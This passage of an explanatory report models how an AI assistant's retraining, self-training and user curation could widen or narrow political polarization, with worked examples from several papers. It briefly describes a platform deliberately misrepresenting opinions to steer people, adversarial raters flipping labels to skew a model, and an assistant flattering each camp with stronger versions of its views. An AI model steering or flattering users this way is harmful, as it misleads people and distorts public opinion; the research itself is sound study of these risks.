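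A 0-to-1 opinion scale has no room for a tenfold increase, but Hardt proves that the same rule can apply to log-odds, which are unbounded. With *a* = 1, camps that start at 40 and 60 percent support end at 31 and 69 percent when *b* is 0.5, and at 2 and 98 percent when *b* is 0.9.

#### Limiting strong feedback

When *b* reaches 1 there is no stable model, because every round adds another *a f*\* and the predictions grow without limit. Regularization can prevent this growth by adding a penalty on large predictions to the training objective. Its usual purpose is to keep a model from fitting noise. A penalty of strength *δ* divides each update by 1 + *δ*, which moves the stable point to *a* / (1 + *δ* − *b*) times *f*\*. Retraining then converges if *b* is between −(1 + *δ*) and 1 + *δ*.

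With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1.5, a penalty of 1 makes the predicted division settle at 2 times the original division and the actual division at 4 times. With a penalty of 3, they settle at 0.4 and 1.6 times. The regularized model predicts less division than there is, which keeps the actual division smaller. However, Anagnostides and colleagues warn that adding enough regularization to guarantee convergence can eliminate the meaningful stable points.

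Normalization rescales the predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining, which suits uses such as ranking posts, where only the order matters. Hardt proves that if positive feedback is equally strong everywhere, the normalized predictions converge to the direction of *f*\* however strong the feedback is, unless they start in exactly the opposite direction. Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the stable signal's ranking of alternatives but not the absolute numbers. For polarization the numbers matter too, because the ranking shows which issues divide people most but not how much they divide them.

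Without normalization, even the ranking of issues by disagreement can change if feedback is stronger on some issues than on others. If *b* is 0.2 for immigration and 0.8 for trade, the gaps settle at 3.75 and 5, so trade, which started as the smaller disagreement, becomes the larger one.

Hardt also shows how to measure *b* from three successive models. In the table, the immigration gap for *b* = 0.5 changes by 3 points and then by 1.5, and the second change divided by the first is *b*. In principle, outsiders could use this method on successive versions of an assistant. It fails if the signal or the feedback changes between versions, and political opinion often changes.

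### Adding conversation between people

In Hardt's least-squares example, people respond only to the platform. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops*, combine retraining with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which people also influence each other. A round begins when the platform shows each person a prediction of that person's opinion. With platform influence *β*, the person starts the round from

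(1 − *β*) × innate opinion + *β* × platform's prediction

People then talk to each other, and their stubbornness ties them to this starting opinion instead of directly to their innate one. Finally, the platform observes the opinions people express and retrains. In the main version of the model, the platform predicts perfectly, so in the next round it shows each person exactly the opinion that person last expressed.

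The two camps from the previous section, with innate opinions of 0.3 and 0.7, show how this works when *β* is 0.5. In the first round, the platform shows people their innate opinions, so the gap starts at its usual 0.4, and talk reduces it to 0.32, with the camps at 0.34 and 0.66. The platform learns these values. In the second round, members of the lower camp start halfway between 0.3 and 0.34, at 0.32, and members of the upper camp start at 0.68. The starting gap is 0.36, and talk reduces it to 0.288. The gap is 0.275 after the third round and eventually settles at 0.267.

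Wu and colleagues prove that such a process always reaches a single end point if a chain of ties connects everyone in the network and at least one person is somewhat stubborn. Stronger platform influence slows the process. In the two-camp example, covering at least nine tenths of the remaining distance to the end point takes three retrainings when *β* is 0.5 and eight when *β* is 0.9. If each retraining were a major version of Grok, eight would take several years.

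#### When opinions converge

The first main result is that, if prediction is perfect, a higher *β* lowers the variance of the final opinions and leaves their average unchanged. This assumes that the network is connected and that everyone has the same number of ties, the same stubbornness and the same *β*, with stubbornness and *β* both strictly between 0 and 1.

The second result is that in a connected network with perfect prediction, where everyone's stubbornness is strictly between 0 and 1, the final opinions approach complete agreement as *β* approaches 1 for everyone. This holds even if people differ in stubbornness or number of ties. The Friedkin-Johnsen model without the platform would leave these people in lasting disagreement. The platform makes each round start close to where the last one ended, so the innate opinions lose their influence.

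The third result is that a platform's predictions can carry one person's influence to someone who ignores everyone else. Wu and colleagues' *How predictions drive consensus* (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, 2026) gives the example of someone who looks at five products on Amazon and buys a laptop. A stranger who views the same five products the next day will probably see that laptop recommended, so the first shopper has influenced the second without any contact. In the model, the platform observes only a connected part of the network, where everyone's stubbornness is strictly between 0 and 1, and uses that group's average opinion as its prediction for everyone else. Wu and colleagues prove that a change in one observed person's innate opinion then shifts the opinion of an unobserved person who ignores all other people, provided that this person gives the platform some weight. The shift is at least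 the original change multiplied by that weight and a positive constant. As *β* approaches 1 for everyone, the whole population again approaches agreement, including the people who ignore their peers.

#### Simulations on two networks

Wu and colleagues tested imperfect predictions in simulations on two real networks. One consisted of 1,789 connected Yelp users who had reviewed the same restaurant, with their star ratings as innate opinions. The other was a sample of 2,163 people from Pokec, a Slovak social network, with innate opinions inferred from the smoking information in their profiles. They compared perfect prediction with three alternatives: the average opinion, least squares, and a more flexible machine-learning method. They fitted each alternative to the opinions of 80 percent of the people and used it to predict the rest.

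With *β* set to 1, the variance in the Yelp network fell close to zero under all four methods. Under perfect prediction, it also fell steadily as *β* rose, even though the variance theorem assumes that users have equal numbers of friends and Yelp users do not. These simulations support the mathematics beyond the conditions it requires, but they provide little evidence of the size of the effect among real people, because only the networks and initial opinions came from data. The responses to peers and to the platform were assumed. Typical stubbornness was only about 0.1, and neither restaurant ratings nor views on smoking divide people into political camps.

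#### Steering one person

A platform could also misrepresent some people's opinions on purpose. Wu and colleagues study how a platform that always shows one person the same value, and predicts perfectly for everyone else, affects another person who ignores the platform entirely. If everyone is connected to everyone else, is equally stubborn and has an innate opinion of 0, the effect on that person grows with the platform's influence on the rest of the population.

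In an example with four people, everyone has a stubbornness of 0.5 and an innate opinion of 0. The platform always shows Ana the value 1, and she gives the platform a weight of 0.5. Ben ignores the platform. If the other two also ignore it, Ana's opinion ends at 0.286 and Ben's at 0.071. If they give the platform a weight of 0.9, Ana's ends at 0.337 and Ben's at 0.123, because the platform keeps showing the other two the opinions they have picked up from Ana.

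The difference between Ana and Ben is 0.214 in both cases. An experiment comparing exposed and unexposed people in the same network would therefore miss the extra effect, which reaches both groups. Wu and colleagues likewise suggest that standard experimental designs may underestimate a platform's power. In their Pokec simulation, where the platform steered a random tenth of users toward 1, a person who ignored the platform moved further with each retraining.

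### The opinion gap when the platform echoes people

The final gap in the two-camp example follows from the same steps. At the start of a round, the gap is (1 − *β*) times the innate gap plus *β* times the last expressed gap, and talk multiplies it by the peer contraction *c*. At the end point the gap no longer changes, so

*g* = *c* × ((1 − *β*) *g*\* + *β g*)

and therefore

*g* = *c*(1 − *β*) / (1 − *cβ*) × *g*\*

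With *c* = 0.8 and an innate gap of 0.4, the result is 0.32 without platform influence, 0.27 at *β* = 0.5 and 0.11 at *β* = 0.9.

A platform can bring camps together by repeating to people what they already think, because their last opinion includes something they learned from the other camp, and the echo carries it into the next round. If the camps are completely separate, *c* is 1, the formula gives the full innate gap, and echoing changes nothing. Wu and colleagues' theorems don't cover that case because they require a connected network.

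The assistant at the end of the previous section also repeated people's opinions back to them, yet it widened the gap slightly, from 0.320 to 0.333. It took attention away from other people, including the other camp, whereas the platform in Wu and colleagues' model takes weight away from innate opinions and leaves the weight on conversation unchanged. The effect of an agreeable assistant may therefore depend on what it replaces. Someone who asks Grok hears less from the other side if this replaces arguing with an opponent, but may not if they do both.

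A platform can also give everyone the same answer, which pulls both camps toward the same point whatever the answer is. The starting gap is then (1 − *β*) times the innate gap, and talk reduces it to *c*(1 − *β*) times the innate gap.

| Platform influence *β* | Echo, camps talk | Common answer, camps talk | Echo, camps separate | Common answer, camps separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
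| 0.5 | 0.267 | 0.160 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| 0.9 | 0.114 | 0.032 | 0.400 | 0.040 |

Giving everyone the same answer narrows the gap between the camps more than echoing users' own views back to them, and it works even when the camps never talk to each other. Grok's public replies are closer to a shared answer, since everyone in a thread can read the same text, while personalized answers are closer to an echo.

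Echoing shrinks some disagreements more than others. In the proof of the variance result, each pattern of disagreement in the network has its own contraction factor. If the two camps are large and their members listen evenly to one another, that factor is 0.5 for differences within a camp. Two members of the same camp whose innate opinions are 0.2 apart end up 0.1 apart after ordinary talk and 0.018 apart when *β* is 0.9. The gap between the camps is three times the distance between these two members after ordinary talk, and six times when *β* is 0.9. Echoing therefore brings opinions closer together overall but makes the two camps more distinct.

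### How much depends on the assumptions

These results assume that the platform measures people's opinions accurately and reports them faithfully. A real assistant learns from posts, where the gap between the camps can be wider than it is among people. Wu and colleagues leave such measurement problems to later work. An assistant that exaggerates the gap could cancel or reverse the narrowing, as calculated in a later section.

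The model also assumes that people move toward what the platform shows them. If they instead back away from a common answer by a fifth of their distance from it, the gap starts at 0.48 and talk reduces it only to 0.384, compared with 0.32 without the platform. Backlash can also narrow the gap when people move away from a prediction about their own camp. In Hardt's formula, such people have a negative *b*, and with *a* = 1 and *b* = −0.5, the division shrinks to two thirds of its original size.

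The effect also depends on how much each camp trusts the platform. If the platform always answers 0.9 and only the upper camp listens, with a weight of 0.5, that camp enters the discussion at 0.8 while the lower camp stays at 0.3. After the camps talk, the gap between them is 0.40, again wider than without the platform. A common answer reliably brings the camps together only if both give it similar weight.

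Another assumption is that people's innate opinions pull them back with the same strength in every round. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, study populations that also carry over something from the previous round. In an example adapted from the paper, the outcome is 1 plus 0.6 times the prediction, and retraining settles at 2.5. If the outcome also includes 0.6 times its own previous value, it rises from 1 to 2.2, 3.6 and 5.4 and keeps growing. In the two-camp example, memory narrows the gap instead, because the opinions people remember partly reflect the other camp's influence. If half the weight on innate opinions moves to people's last expressed opinions, the gap at *β* = 0.5 falls from 0.27 to 0.20.

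Wu and colleagues keep the network fixed, but in Chitra and Musco's model, a ranking algorithm can weaken ties between camps. If people's attention to the other camp falls from 1/8 to 1/32, the gap rises from 0.32 to 0.38 without platform influence. With an echoing platform and a *β* of 0.9, it more than doubles, from 0.11 to 0.25. The echo still leaves the camps closer than they would be without it, but their agreement depends much more on the few conversations between them.

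## What happens when a model trains on its own output

In the models of the previous section, the platform learned only from the opinions people expressed. A language model can also learn from text that its earlier versions wrote, as Grok does. Most research on this process, called self-training, leaves out readers' opinions, so it can be used to predict which political views an assistant will keep expressing, but not what people will believe.

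### Model collapse

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the term "model collapse" widely known with a 2024 paper in *Nature*, for which they repeatedly trained language models on the models' own output. According to *RAG Collapse* (2026), word probabilities became more and more concentrated, answers lost variety, and the text eventually no longer resembled the original data. *Technohybridism* (2026) recounts that Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in 2024 that developers can avoid collapse by adding model-written text to the human text instead of replacing the human text.

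Part of the later dispute is over what "collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. In one case, two groups disagreed about the same graph, in which an image generator's error doubled within five rounds of retraining and then levelled off. The group that ran the experiment called this collapse because it counted any increase in error, while Gerstgrasser's group counted only error that grows without limit.

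The definition of model collapse would also matter for politics. In a simple test from Shumailov's 2023 preprint, a computer repeatedly fits a bell curve to samples from the previous curve. The curve narrows toward a single point while its center drifts at random. If the curve described political opinions, their spread would vanish, which counts as collapse under one definition, and their average would move in an unpredictable direction, which counts as collapse under another.

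Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most alarming predictions rest on the unrealistic assumption that developers delete all earlier data in every round, but they take the loss of rare content more seriously. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traces some of the fastest declines to software that reuses the same random seed. This makes the model repeat the same phrases, and training on them then entrenches them. Without that repetition, about 98 percent of the four-word sequences in two small models' output were still unique after three generations. Five models still drifted slowly, and three became incoherent even though their variety scores stayed high.

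### How rare views disappear

Suppose 1 percent of a model's posts express a certain view, and a developer trains the next model on 100 of the model's posts, chosen at random. The probability that none of the 100 expresses the view is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. In that case, a model that learned only from these posts would give the view a probability of zero, and further training on its own output could not bring it back.

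Real training sets are far larger, and a view's chance of surviving depends on how many examples of it they contain. In a million posts, a view with a 1 percent share appears about 10,000 times and is very unlikely to be lost by chance. A view with a one-in-a-million share is again missing with probability 0.37. Sampling alone poses little danger to large political camps. If two camps each start with half the posts, one will eventually disappear, but this takes an average of about 140 rounds with 100 posts per round, and about 1.4 million rounds with a million posts per round.

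Hardt shows that, with unlimited data, a model that trained perfectly on its own output would not change. The losses come from finite samples, imperfect learning, and the way models choose words. Many systems use a "temperature" setting below 1, which makes likely words even more likely. Suppose a single word decides which side a post takes, and 10 percent of posts take the minority side. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so the minority's share falls to 1.2 percent in one round and 0.015 percent in the next. Unlike bad luck in sampling, a low temperature can quickly remove a large minority.

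*RAG Collapse* finds that a model's responses collapse even without retraining when it retrieves documents it wrote. Grok's public replies could cause this if its live search returned enough of them.

### How much fresh text is enough

Fresh human text counteracts these losses. Hardt's analysis assumes that what people write stays the same, and it defines the error as the distance between the model's writing and theirs. If a share *s* of the training data comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh human text, each retraining multiplies the error by *s*. With *s* = 0.9, 35 percent of the original error remains after ten rounds.

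Developers usually keep their old data, though, so each round adds human and model-written text to a growing pool. After *t* rounds, roughly *t*^(−*f*) of the original error remains, where *f* is the fresh share, the fraction of each round's added text that humans wrote. With a fresh share of one half, about a tenth of the error remains after 100 rounds.

The table shows how many rounds it takes to remove nine tenths of the error. The figures for the growing pool are for a developer who starts with as much data as each round adds.

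| Fresh share | Train on the latest mix only | Train on a growing pool |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 127 |
| 20% | 11 | about 143,000 |
| 10% | 22 | about 15 billion |

Keeping old data protects rare views, as Gerstgrasser's group found, but it also preserves the first model's mistakes. Suppose people's posts show an opinion gap of 0.50 between two camps, while the first assistant conveys a gap of 0.70. With a fresh share of 10 percent, ten rounds reduce the assistant's gap to 0.57 if the developer discards old data, but only to 0.66 if the developer keeps it.

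Human posts on a platform are no longer fully fresh data once the people writing them have read the assistant's output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that biased AI writing assistants shift their users' opinions and that AI help changes the meaning of what people write. Suppose half the training data comes from people, but a fifth of what they write echoes the assistant. The fresh share is then 40 percent, and each round of training multiplies the error by 0.6 instead of 0.5. Here the echo slows the correction but does not prevent it. If readers permanently adopt the assistant's views, however, even the text counted as fresh will contain them, and filtering out posts by AI accounts will not remove that text.

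### Users who choose what survives

People also influence which model outputs end up in the next training set, a process called curation. Users' ratings of Grok's answers are one example. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) bases its model of curation on image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four pictures and lets the user pick one to enlarge. In the paper's model, each output has a reward *r*, and the user picks an output with a probability proportional to *e*ʳ. The next version of the generator trains on the picks.

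Now suppose that the outputs are political posts and users choose between two at a time. If a share *p* of the posts favors camp A, both candidates favor A with probability *p*², and the pair is mixed with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If camp A wins 60 percent of mixed pairs, its share in the next round is

*p*² + 0.6 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p* + 0.2*p*(1 − *p*)

A's share rises from 0.50 to 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 in the first three rounds, reaches 0.89 after ten, and keeps approaching 1. A mild preference is enough to remove camp B from the assistant's output, so one side dominates rather than the output splitting into two poles. A's share rises faster when users have more candidates to choose from. With the same preference and a very large number of candidates, it would reach 0.98 after ten rounds.

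Ferbach and colleagues prove the general version. In each round, the average of *e*ʳ rises by at least an amount proportional to its variance, and the variance eventually shrinks to zero. If the first model has some chance of producing the highest-rated outputs, later models eventually produce only those.

Including human text in the training data limits this effect. In the example, if half the training data is human text that favors the two camps equally, camp A's share settles at 0.55. If only a tenth is human text, it settles at 0.79. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays within a fixed distance of the human data if the curated part of the training data is small enough. When curation chooses between pairs of outputs, that means less than half.

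They tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, their model generated 50,000 images, of which simulated users kept 2,500. When the reward favored airplanes, airplanes dominated the output within ten rounds. In another test, the reward was a classifier's confidence in its own label, whatever the label was. The classes' shares of the output still became unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. The shares stayed roughly equal when two thirds of the training data was real. A political counterpart would be users who reward clear writing and an assistant that happens to write one side's arguments more clearly.

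### When users disagree

The 60 percent in the example could mean that every user leans slightly toward camp A, or that 60 percent of users always pick camp A's posts and 40 percent always pick camp B's. With two candidates, the result is the same in both cases, and camp B disappears even when 40 percent of users support it.

More candidates help the minority, because its supporters can pick a post from their own side whenever there is at least one. Camp A's share settles at 80 percent with three candidates, 68 percent with four, and 60 percent with very many, which matches its share of users. In this example, a camp survives if its share of users is greater than one divided by the number of candidates.

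Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, study the case with very many candidates. Each choice follows one preference with probability *q* and a conflicting one otherwise. They prove that if the answers favored under the two preferences are different enough, both kinds survive, with shares close to *q* and 1 − *q*. The share of all other answers shrinks by at least a constant factor in every round. In the clearest case, they show that this split is a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for a fair compromise between two parties. But the compromise is in how often each side's favorites appear, so each answer can still be entirely one-sided.

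This is the curation result closest to polarization, because the middle can disappear while both poles remain. The theorem assumes that users do not favor anything outside the two poles. The same update rule shows when that assumption fails. Suppose two equally large groups never pick each other's posts but sometimes pick a compromise. The compromise spreads if people choose it over a post from their own side more than a third of the time, and dies out if they choose it less often. If it starts at 20 percent of the output and people choose it over their own side's post one time in five, its share falls to 11, 6 and then 3 percent over three updates. If they choose it three times in seven, its share rises to 27, 36 and then 46 percent.

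Falahati and colleagues found a similar threshold in a simulation with artificial data. Two separate clusters remained when two preferences were far apart, but preferences less than about 2 units apart produced a single compromise. They also trained GPT-2, a small language model, with simulated users who preferred texts of two different lengths. The model's texts stayed more varied in length when the preferred lengths were further apart.

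Their CIFAR-10 experiment is less reassuring for minorities. They measured variety by entropy, which is 0 if all images belong to one class and 2.3 if all ten classes are equally common. Entropy was 1.10 with two equally frequent preferences and 0.03 with a single preference. With a 30–70 split between the preferences, it was 0.04. Images split 30–70 between two classes would have an entropy of 0.61, so the less frequent preference had almost no effect on the final output. A small number of candidates could explain this, as in the example with pairs.

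### Preferences that change and users who cheat

Users' preferences may move toward what the assistant writes. In the two-candidate example, suppose camp A wins mixed pairs as often as its posts appear. A small early lead then decides which side dominates, with A's share rising to 1 if it starts at 0.55 and falling to 0 if it starts at 0.45.

Wei and colleagues prove a general version, which they call "winner lock-in". When a model trains only on curated output, it can converge on any single output if both the model and its users start close enough to that output. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, an initial preference for airplanes raised the share of airplanes from about 10 percent to more than 95 percent in 20 rounds, while an initial preference for cats led to cats instead.

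They also prove that with enough real data there is only one end point, whatever the starting preference. This requires an own-output share below 0.3 percent even when users' preferences affect their choices only moderately (a sharpness of 1 in the model). In practice, a much smaller share of real data had a clear effect. With 90 percent real data and a sharpness of 5, all ten classes stayed close to equal. With 50 percent real data, four of the less favored classes fell from 10 percent each to between 6 and 8 percent.

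The model uses one set of preferences for all users, so it can show a population drifting toward one side but not two camps moving apart. The researchers leave the study of platforms with different groups of users to later work.

Some users may also try to manipulate the outcome. If more than one in six users always picked camp B's posts in the original example, camp A would win fewer than half of the mixed pairs and disappear instead of camp B. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) proves that the model still moves toward what genuine users want if the manipulators' ratings correlate positively with genuine users' ratings, but there is no such guarantee if the correlation is negative.

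In the CIFAR-10 experiment, simulated attackers reversed 20 percent of the preference labels. When they chose those labels strategically, the model produced mostly the classes that users liked least. Random reversals did much less damage. Adding real data moved the model's output toward the real mix of classes but did not restore the mix users preferred. The real mix may be the better target for an assistant that should reflect what both camps write.

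### Several assistants that learn from each other

Other companies' models can learn from Grok's public posts, and Grok can learn from theirs. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyzes networks of models that train on each other's output. Whether a model collapses depends on whether output from unstable sources can reach it, directly or through other models. A model can train only on synthetic text and remain stable if that text comes from a stable model.

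Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models with different users. They prove that both models stabilize if each gets enough real data. But when one model's users curate more, that model can end up further from what they want, because its output changes the other model, whose output then enters the first model's training data.

The researchers tested this with two image generators, one for users who preferred warm colors and one for users who preferred cool colors. Half of each model's training data was real and half was curated. They then added 2,000 curated images for the warm model, which raised its curated share to 60 percent. This brought the warm model closer to its users' taste when at most 30 percent of its synthetic data came from the other model. In a setting where more of it did, the extra curation moved the warm model further from their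 taste. If two political camps used separate assistants that learned from each other, stronger partisan ratings might likewise fail to make each assistant more partisan. Color preferences are much simpler than political ones, though, and no one rated these images by hand.

Andrew Peterson's idea of "knowledge collapse" extends the concern from models to people. If people get most of their information from AI systems that favor common views, rarer ones can drop out of public knowledge even though the posts and books that contain them still exist. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) defines it as "a degradation to a narrow and inaccurate set of ideas".

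Researchers tested whether having several models helps when models train on their own output. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small language models, pooled what the models wrote and trained them on it for ten rounds. A single model predicted the original text best at first but then deteriorated quickly. Over all ten rounds, the group of four had the lowest average error. Having several models still helped when the researchers replaced a tenth of the synthetic text with original text in each round.

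This doesn't mean that giving each political camp its own assistant would preserve a shared range of views. Hodel and West divided the text at random and reshuffled the pooled output every round, so each model kept training on output from all the others. Assistants trained only on their own camp's output would lose the benefit of that mixing.

### What happens to the gap

These mechanisms can move the usual measures of polarization in different directions. Suppose an assistant's political text is split evenly between camps A and B. Within each camp, 70 percent of the text is at the mainstream position (0.3 for A, 0.7 for B), 20 percent is at the middle position (0.5), and 10 percent is at an extreme position (0.1 or 0.9).

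| Change in the assistant's text | Possible cause | Gap | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| The extremes disappear | Finite samples or low temperature | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| The middle disappears | Two groups of users who reject compromise | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Camp B disappears | One-sided ratings, an early lead or manipulation | None left to measure | 0.11 |
| Only the middle remains | Two groups of users who accept compromise | 0 | 0 |

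When the two extreme minority views disappear from the assistant's output, the gap shrinks from 0.36 to 0.31. This looks like depolarization, even though the people who hold those views may not have changed their minds. If the rare views are moderate instead, losing them widens the gap. A view that doesn't fit on the scale, such as a small religious group's reason for opposing both camps, can disappear without affecting any of these numbers.

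None of these models includes dislike between the camps, so they can't be used to predict affective polarization. An assistant that writes only one side's views might increase that dislike even as its text becomes less varied.

Fresh human text can reverse all the changes in the table, provided that people from both camps keep posting. If people in camp B leave the platform because the assistant no longer expresses their views, the fresh text will come mostly from camp A. This sorting would then make the one-sided output permanent, even if the developer used a large share of human posts.

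## The three theories in one calculation

The opinion models above describe how people respond to each other and to a platform that reports their views faithfully. Most of the self-training models describe an assistant that distorts what it learns, but they leave out its readers. This section combines the two kinds of model in one calculation about two political camps. The calculation is this report's own illustration, not a published result. Its numbers are invented, so it can show which conditions would make the loop widen the gap between the camps, but not whether Grok meets them.

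### Two equations

The equation for people comes from Wu and colleagues' model, except that the gap the assistant conveys, *f*, can now differ from the gap people last expressed. After people talk, the gap between the camps is

*g* = *c* × ((1 − *β*) *g*\* + *β f*)

As before, *g*\* is the innate gap, *β* is the weight people give the assistant, and *c* is the peer contraction, which was 0.8 in the two-camp example.

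The equation for the assistant extends Hardt's analysis of mixed training data. A share *s* of the data comes from the assistant's previous version and the rest from people. The new version then multiplies the gap in that mixture by an exaggeration factor, *k*:

next *f* = *k* × ((1 − *s*) *g* + *s f*)

If *k* is 1, the assistant conveys the division in its data faithfully. If the data show a gap of 0.30 and the assistant conveys 0.36, *k* is 1.2.

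Suppose *k* is 1.2, *s* is 0.3, *β* is 0.3 and the innate gap is 0.4. Before the assistant arrives, talk reduces the gap to 0.32. The assistant's first version trains only on people's posts and conveys a gap of 1.2 × 0.32, or 0.384. People then start from a gap of 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.384 = 0.395, which talk reduces to 0.316. So far the assistant has brought the camps slightly closer together.

The second version learns partly from people, who are now 0.316 apart, and partly from the first version, which conveyed a gap of 0.384. The gap in the mixture is 0.337, and the assistant widens it to 0.404. After the next round of talk, the camps are 0.321 apart, slightly further than before the assistant arrived. The gap between the camps then rises to 0.324 and settles at 0.327. A researcher who stopped measuring after the first version would have concluded that the assistant reduces polarization.

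At the end point, the assistant's gap no longer changes, so *f* = *k*(1 − *s*) *g* + *ks f*. Collecting the terms in *f* gives *f* = *K g*, where

*K* = *k*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ks*)

*K* is the effective exaggeration, the assistant's gap divided by people's gap once the process has settled. Putting *K g* in place of *f* in the equation for people gives

*g* / *g*\* = *c*(1 − *β*) / (1 − *cβK*)

The process settles only if *ks* and *cβK* are both below 1. If *ks* is 1 or more, the assistant's exaggeration of its own earlier text alone keeps the gap growing. If *cβK* is 1 or more, the gap keeps growing because people adopt the exaggeration and post it back. With *k* at 1.2 and the other values as above, both conditions hold until *s* reaches about 0.78. Above that, the formula has no stable end point, and real camps would move apart until they reached the ends of the opinion scale.

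### When the loop widens the gap

Without an assistant, *g* / *g*\* is simply *c*. The loop produces a wider gap than that exactly when

*K* > 1 / *c*

This is because the assistant takes weight away from people's innate opinions. It widens the gap only if the views it conveys are further apart than the innate opinions they replace. But the assistant learns from people who have already talked to each other, which has shrunk the gap between them to *c* times its innate size. If *c* is 0.8, the assistant has to exaggerate their differences by a factor of more than 1.25 to widen the gap.

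The table uses a *c* of 0.8 and a *β* of 0.3.

| Assistant | *k* | *s* | *K* | *g* / *g*\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 0.80 |
| Same answer for both camps | 0 | any | 0 | 0.56 |
| Softens the division | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Softens it and learns from its own output | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Conveys it faithfully | 1 | any below 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Exaggerates it | 1.2 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.79 |
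| Exaggerates it and learns from its own output | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.31 | 0.82 |
| Exaggerates it and learns mostly from its own output | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.71 | 0.95 |

An assistant that exaggerates by a fifth still narrows the gap slightly, from 0.80 to 0.79 of the innate gap, if it learns only from people. If 30 percent of what it learns from is its own output, the same assistant widens the gap to 0.82. It begins to widen the gap when that share passes about 17 percent.

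If *k* is 1, the own-output share has no effect on the end point, as in Hardt's analysis, but it does slow the process down. Covering nine tenths of the distance takes two retrainings when *s* is 0 and seven when *s* is 0.6. For other values of *k*, the formula for *K* can be rearranged to show what own output does:

*K* − 1 = (*k* − 1) / (1 − *ks*)

Training on its own output increases the assistant's departure from faithfulness, whether it exaggerates or softens, but the increase is larger for exaggeration. At an own-output share of 0.3, an exaggeration of 0.20 (*k* = 1.2) becomes 0.31, and a softening of 0.20 (*k* = 0.8) becomes 0.26.

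Platform influence, *β*, does not appear in the threshold, so it determines the size of the effect but not its direction. If *β* is 0.9 instead of 0.3, the assistant with a *K* of 1.20 narrows the gap to 0.59 times the innate gap, while the one with a *K* of 1.31 widens it to 1.45 times. A small difference in exaggeration then decides whether the camps end up much closer together or further apart than they would be without any influence.

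Talk between the camps raises the threshold. If the camps never talk to each other, *c* is 1 and any exaggeration by the assistant widens the gap. With a *β* of 0.3, an assistant with a *k* of 1.2 that learns only from people would then leave the camps 1.09 times as far apart as their innate opinions. If everyone listened equally to both camps, *c* would be 0.5, and the assistant would have to more than double the division to widen the gap.

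### What could make an assistant exaggerate or soften

The equations assume that people's posts are as far apart as their opinions, which is wrong if the most extreme users write the most. In the five-person example at the start of this report, the gap was 0.66 in the posts and 0.50 among the people, a ratio of 1.31. Such an imbalance affects only the human part of the data, so it multiplies *K* by 1.31. Even a perfectly faithful assistant would then be past the threshold, and the gap would settle at 0.82 times the innate gap.

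The effect also depends on how a model chooses its answers. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) give the example of indistinguishable photographs of health workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors. The most accurate classifier labels every new photograph "nurse", whereas one that picks labels at random in the original proportions preserves the mix. The same can happen with opinions. Suppose 40 percent of posts from one camp and 60 percent from the other support a policy. An assistant that always gives each camp its own majority view widens the gap from 20 points to 100, so *k* is 5. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments with language models, toxicity and repetition grew more when the models searched for the most likely text than when they sampled.

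Flattery raises *k* if the assistant tells each camp a stronger version of its views. If the assistant only repeats people's views to them, *k* is 1 and the gap narrows, provided the camps talk to each other. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained models on feedback labeled with the user's party. Naming a party then changed about a fifth of one model's answers but hardly any of another's, so the tendency to flatter seems to vary widely between models.

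A language model may exaggerate an opinion just by putting it into words. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 residents of an invented town who debated whether to expand rail or keep the roads. Each resident's belief was a number stored outside the language model. The model expressed that belief in a short comment, then read the comment and scored the opinion in it. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, moderate opinions on both sides were scored as more extreme than the original beliefs, which corresponds to a *k* above 1. The experiment can't separate exaggeration in the writing from exaggeration in the reading, and no person read the comments in the debate.

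Training for neutrality lowers *k*. If four fifths of every answer is the same for both camps and the rest reflects the reader's own side, *k* is 0.2. If everyone gets the same public answer, *k* is zero. Grok's replies in threads come close to this only if both camps see the same threads and understand the answers the same way.

A narrow gap does not mean that people are right. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model one AI adviser that learns from all its users and gives all of them the same estimate of some unknown quantity. People treat the estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own beliefs, so they count those beliefs twice. The outcome depends on

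number of users × the AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI

where a trust of 1 means taking another's stated confidence at face value. If this product is above 1, the group becomes confident in a false answer. With 100 users, trust of slightly more than 0.1 in each direction is enough. Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with a language model. On the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the simulated people started in two clusters and were almost all in one place after 200 rounds. In the terms used here, polarization had nearly vanished, whether or not the view they settled on was a good one.

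### Slant and the gap

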